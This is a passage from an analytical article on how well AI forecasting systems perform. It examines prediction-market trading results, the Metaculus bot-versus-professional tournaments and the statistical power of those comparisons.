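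However, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money, which *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) investigates. Suppose ten markets all have a price of 50 cents. In nine of them, the forecaster says 51% and the true probability is 49%. In the tenth, the forecaster says 58%, which is the true probability. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market. But someone who follows the forecasts and buys one contract in each market would on average lose 9 cents on the first nine and gain only 8 on the tenth.

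The trader should instead buy more contracts where the disagreement is larger. Buying eight in the tenth market and one in each of the others gives an expected profit of 55 cents before costs. In general, if the forecast is p, the price is m and the outcome is X, buying p − m contracts (or selling, if this is negative) earns (p − m)(X − m). Twice this profit equals

[(m − X)² − (p − X)²] + (p − m)².

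The part in square brackets is the forecaster's Brier advantage over the market, and the last term is never negative. So before costs, this strategy turns any Brier advantage into profit, and even a forecaster slightly less accurate than the market can make money. Profit is evidence that a forecast contains information that the price lacks, but not that it is more accurate than the price.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* derives a betting strategy that links accuracy to profit in any prediction market and reports a small live test. An agent using Google's Gemini 3 traded in 129 markets on the exchange Kalshi over 26 trading days. It returned 24.2% after trimming, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.35. If that ratio is annualized, as is usual, the average daily return was only about one standard error above zero.

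*Prediction Arena* (2026) reported a longer test with real money, in which six models traded on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026, and lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Over the same period, their losses averaged 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. Trading results depend on the exchange and the size of the bets as well as on forecasting. One version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but a trader with that win rate would still lose money if the contracts cost 75 cents each.

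Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 69% of Polymarket users lose money, so a model that loses money there is not necessarily worse than a typical human trader.

In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past Kalshi trading in cryptocurrency, weather and sports. They found that fees and losing contracts can make frequent trading unprofitable. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average could remain competitive when prices were volatile, even though it uses no information about the event.

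A trader can profit on one prediction market by copying prices from another. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded on Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on national presidential contracts. In governor races, the same strategy would have lost money, while believing Kalshi's prices and trading on Polymarket would have made 23 cents per dollar. The presidential profit depended on one election, so it may have been luck. But an AI system that profits on Kalshi could be copying Polymarket's prices without doing any forecasting.

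### Reported winnings

The most striking profits are self-reported. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but notes that the second result could be luck.

Such stories are a selected sample, because founders whose bots lost money have little reason to mention it. At fair prices and without fees, betting leaves expected wealth unchanged, so no strategy has a better than 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the success of one trader chosen in advance, but a better one if tens of thousands of people gamble small sums and we hear only from the most successful. A full trading record would help show whether the profit was luck, because profit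 spread over thousands of unrelated bets is much less likely to be luck than profit from a few large wins.

Even if the winnings came from skill, that skill may not have been better judgment. Alexander points out that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a human would need hours to find. The founder also told Alexander that he could not repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. This suggests that the AI was good at finding badly priced contracts, which is different from forecasting a given question better than a superforecaster.

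### The Federal Reserve test

In a *Financial Times* backtest of US interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the test included controls for the models' training cutoffs. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

The system's explanations suggest why its accuracy was so close to the market's. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers." A week before the September 2025 meeting, its explanation listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices, as starting points. These explanations are more direct evidence than a correlation that the system depended on prices, although they may not fully describe how it reached its forecasts.

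The superforecasters have a better record on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* comparison in which the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–2025. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while futures prices moved towards no further rate rises. The superforecasters were right, but this is one episode that the company chose after the fact.

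Forecasters have little room to beat the market on interest rate decisions just before a meeting. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study that found Kalshi had made no errors on these decisions. Forecasters have more room to show skill months ahead, but several forecasts of the same meeting are still scored against one outcome.

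The *Financial Times* test covered at most about 14 scheduled meetings. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, which combined four central banks, covered 25. Suppose the true probability of the expected decision is always 95%, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 90%. By the earlier formula, a test would need about 600 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 75 years of Federal Reserve meetings at eight a year.

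## Metaculus tournaments: professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus runs a series of live bot tournaments, formerly called AI Benchmarking and now called FutureEval. Bots cannot see the forecasts they have to match, and professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same questions at about the same time. This avoids the outdated human baseline that weakens the parity claim on ForecastBench. The main weakness is that the bots and Pros share only about 100 questions per tournament.

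### How Metaculus picks the questions and the bot team

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament that ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026. A new question opened every two hours, and bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions. Pros had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, so the bots had slightly newer information than any Pro who forecast early and did not update.

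Bots can still see other people's forecasts when the Pros' forecasts are hidden. After the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus surveyed 19 bot makers, and 7 said their bots checked forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. This is legitimate, but some of a bot's accuracy may therefore come from human forecasters.

Metaculus chooses the ten-bot team based on questions that the Pros did not answer. In spring 2026, Cassi AI's bot and jonahSingerbot were in the top ten over all the questions but not on the bot-only questions, so laertes and nostreambot made the team instead. On the Pros' questions, Cassi's bot and jonahSingerbot were among the six best bots, while laertes and nostreambot were outside the top ten. Choosing the team from the full leaderboard would have included Cassi's bot and jonahSingerbot partly because they had done well on the questions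 used to compare the bots with the Pros.

### Six comparisons

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros (negative if the bots did worse) and the smallest gap each comparison could reliably detect.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
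| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that season, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. His p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, implies almost the same standard error.

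On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1% less.

### The gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026

The bot team's score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. This is about four standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But that quarter was the bots' worst result, and using the worst of four results as the baseline exaggerates the improvement. Metaculus noted at the time that the true score might have been about −15 in every season, and the weighted average of the four results is −15. The rise from −15 is 13.7 points, still more than four standard errors. The summer result, with new questions and a newly selected team, was also far above −15.

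A change in the mix of question types does not explain the rise either. Bots had done especially badly on multiple-choice questions, and spring 2026 had fewer of them. But with the spring 2026 mix, the bots would still have scored about −18.7 in the second-quarter 2025 tournament.

The spring questions may also have been easier. The standard deviation of the head-to-head scores fell from about 42 points to 18, so the two teams' forecasts were much more alike, as they would be on questions with obvious answers. If the average gap had shrunk only in proportion to the standard deviation, it would have been about −8.7, which is outside the spring interval.

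One of Metaculus' own bots, which used GPT-4o with few changes, fell from 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. This suggests that the other bots were getting better, although the gap between the bots and the Pros did not shrink in that time. Metaculus thought the Pros might have improved too. They had better AI tools for research, though those it asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more. The Pro baseline is therefore up to date, but it measures people forecasting with help from AI.

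Metaculus lists no comparison with Pros for its fall 2025 tournament, so we can't tell whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

### Who is ahead now

Neither 2026 result shows whether the Pros or the bots are better. If the Pros' true lead were the 1.25 points measured in spring, confirming it would take about 1,650 questions with the same spread of scores. At 100 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, collecting that many would take more than five years.

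The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of a tie because the comparison was less precise. A Pro lead of more than 6 points is compatible with the summer result but not with the spring result. The reported p-values are also not directly comparable, because the spring value of 0.247 is one-sided and the summer value of 0.935 is two-sided. The two-sided value for spring is about 0.49.

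If the summer comparison used about 100 questions, its scores had a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, up from 18 in spring. A single question could account for the whole increase if one team gave the actual outcome 70% and the other 5%, and so could moderately larger disagreements on many questions.

If the true gap was the same in both seasons, the combined estimate is a Pro lead of 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from a Pro lead of 4.1 to a bot lead of 2.1. The Pros have had the better score in all six comparisons, but only the last two are evidence about current bots. If the teams were now equal, the Pros would still score better in both a quarter of the time.

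An equivalence test would not support a strong claim of equality either. It would show that the teams were equal to within about 4.3 points in the spring and about 5.6 in the summer. A gap of 4.3 points is roughly what results when the Pros give the actual outcome 80% and the bots give it 77%, which might matter to somebody who relies on many such forecasts.

All these figures treat the questions as independent. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, but gives every question full weight in the Pro comparison. If the score differences within a season had a correlation of 0.02, the 99 spring questions would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference would rise from 5 points to 9. With the same correction in every season, the rise from −15 would still be about 2.6 standard errors, so the narrowing would remain significant.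 It would be even harder to tell whether the pros or the bots are ahead.

### Why the Pros won most questions but not the average

Metaculus reports that the Pros outscored the bots on 63 of the 99 spring questions (64%). If each team had an even chance on every question, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 0.009). The Pros clearly won by this test, even though the average gap in scores was far from significant.

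The sign test measures how often the Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the bots did. It counts a win by 1 point the same as a win by 100. The average head-to-head score reflects the size of each win, and Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were larger. If the Pros won their 63 questions by an average of 10 points, the bots must have won the other 36 by about 14.

A team can win most questions even if its forecasts are worse. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, the bots correctly forecast 20%, and the Pros forecast 15%. The Pros win by 6 points in the 80% of cases where the event does not happen, and the bots win by 29 points in the 20% where it does. The bots therefore have the better expected score, by 0.9 points per question.

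Slightly bolder forecasts by the Pros would produce this pattern, whether or not the boldness was a mistake. If the event's true chance were 10%, the Pros' 15% would be the better forecast, and they would win even more often. The sign test is therefore good evidence that the two teams' forecasts differed systematically, but not that either team's were more accurate. The average score measures accuracy, but 99 questions were too few for it to separate the teams. An evaluator who chose between these tests after seeing the results could have reported either a clear Pro victory or a near tie. Metaculus used the average as its main result, as it had in earlier seasons.

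### One bot, ten bots or all of them

The near tie also depends on using a small team of the best bots. In spring 2026, the bot that did best on the bot-only questions scored −4.51 against the Pros on its own. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Picking the team size with the best result would slightly overstate the team's performance because of the winner's curse. Metaculus avoided this by keeping the team at ten, though the choice between two and ten would have made little difference.

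Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores might suggest. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros ranked above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, and in summer, four did. The Pros' results within each tournament were not independent, because they answered the same questions and could read one another's forecasts. The number of bots also rose from 96 to 173 to 274, which made it more likely that some bot would rank near the top by luck.

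The individual ranking uses total points, which penalizes bots that miss questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Missing those particular questions may have raised its average.

### Question types and short horizons

The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. According to Wilson and Bash's report on the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus then added multiple-choice questions and numeric ones, which require a probability distribution over possible values. The table shows the bot team's score by question type, with the number of Pro questions in brackets.

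| Question type | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 (55) | −2.5 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.0 (9) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.5 (27) |

The bots improved on all three question types, which supports the conclusion that the gap narrowed. The differences between types in spring 2026 are much less reliable. If each type had the overall standard deviation of 18 points, the minimum detectable difference would be about 6 points for yes-or-no questions, 10 for numeric ones and 17 for multiple choice. Each spring score is smaller than the minimum for its type, and Metaculus advises against giving these scores much credence.

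The bots' lead on numeric questions may also have a technical cause. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put probability only on whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores but required no knowledge of the event, and the Pros could not easily copy it because they had to set their distributions by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

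Good Judgment fairly objects that Metaculus' tournament questions are all short-term. The spring questions opened in January or later and resolved by the end of May, so the results provide no direct evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, where there is less recent news for a bot to find.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and bots. It has new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes for the fall season (Metaculus, 2026). In summer 2026, AI systems took the top two places. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that no AI had won before. In the previous season, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

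Luck has a large influence on who wins. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Cup has only about fifty questions a season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on August 20, shortly before the summer season ended. The bot laertes was first with 661 points, two people were second and third, and two bots were fourth and fifth. The fifth-place bot had 533 points, which is about 2.6 points per question behind laertes over fifty questions. If scores in the Cup are as noisy as the Pros' individual scores in the spring bot tournament, each entrant's average score per question has a standard error of about 5 points.

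There are also many entrants. *AI forecasting in 2026* counts 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, 54 of whom forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Among 54 equally skilled entrants with independent errors, the winner's average would be about 11 points better than their true skill. Shared errors would reduce this, but probably not enough to make a lead of one or two points meaningful.

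A large number of entrants can also make an ordinary result look impressive. One of Metaculus' own bots, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in that Cup, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but below the middle of the 54 regular participants.

The number of bots near the top is better evidence than who came first, because it depends less on one entrant's luck. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August. That supports his view that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, although bots that use the same models may all do well on the same questions. It doesn't support Alexander's stronger claim that AI has caught up, which cites both the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence. People enter the Cup as individuals, whereas the bots in FutureEval face the combined forecast of ten Pros and have not yet beaten it.
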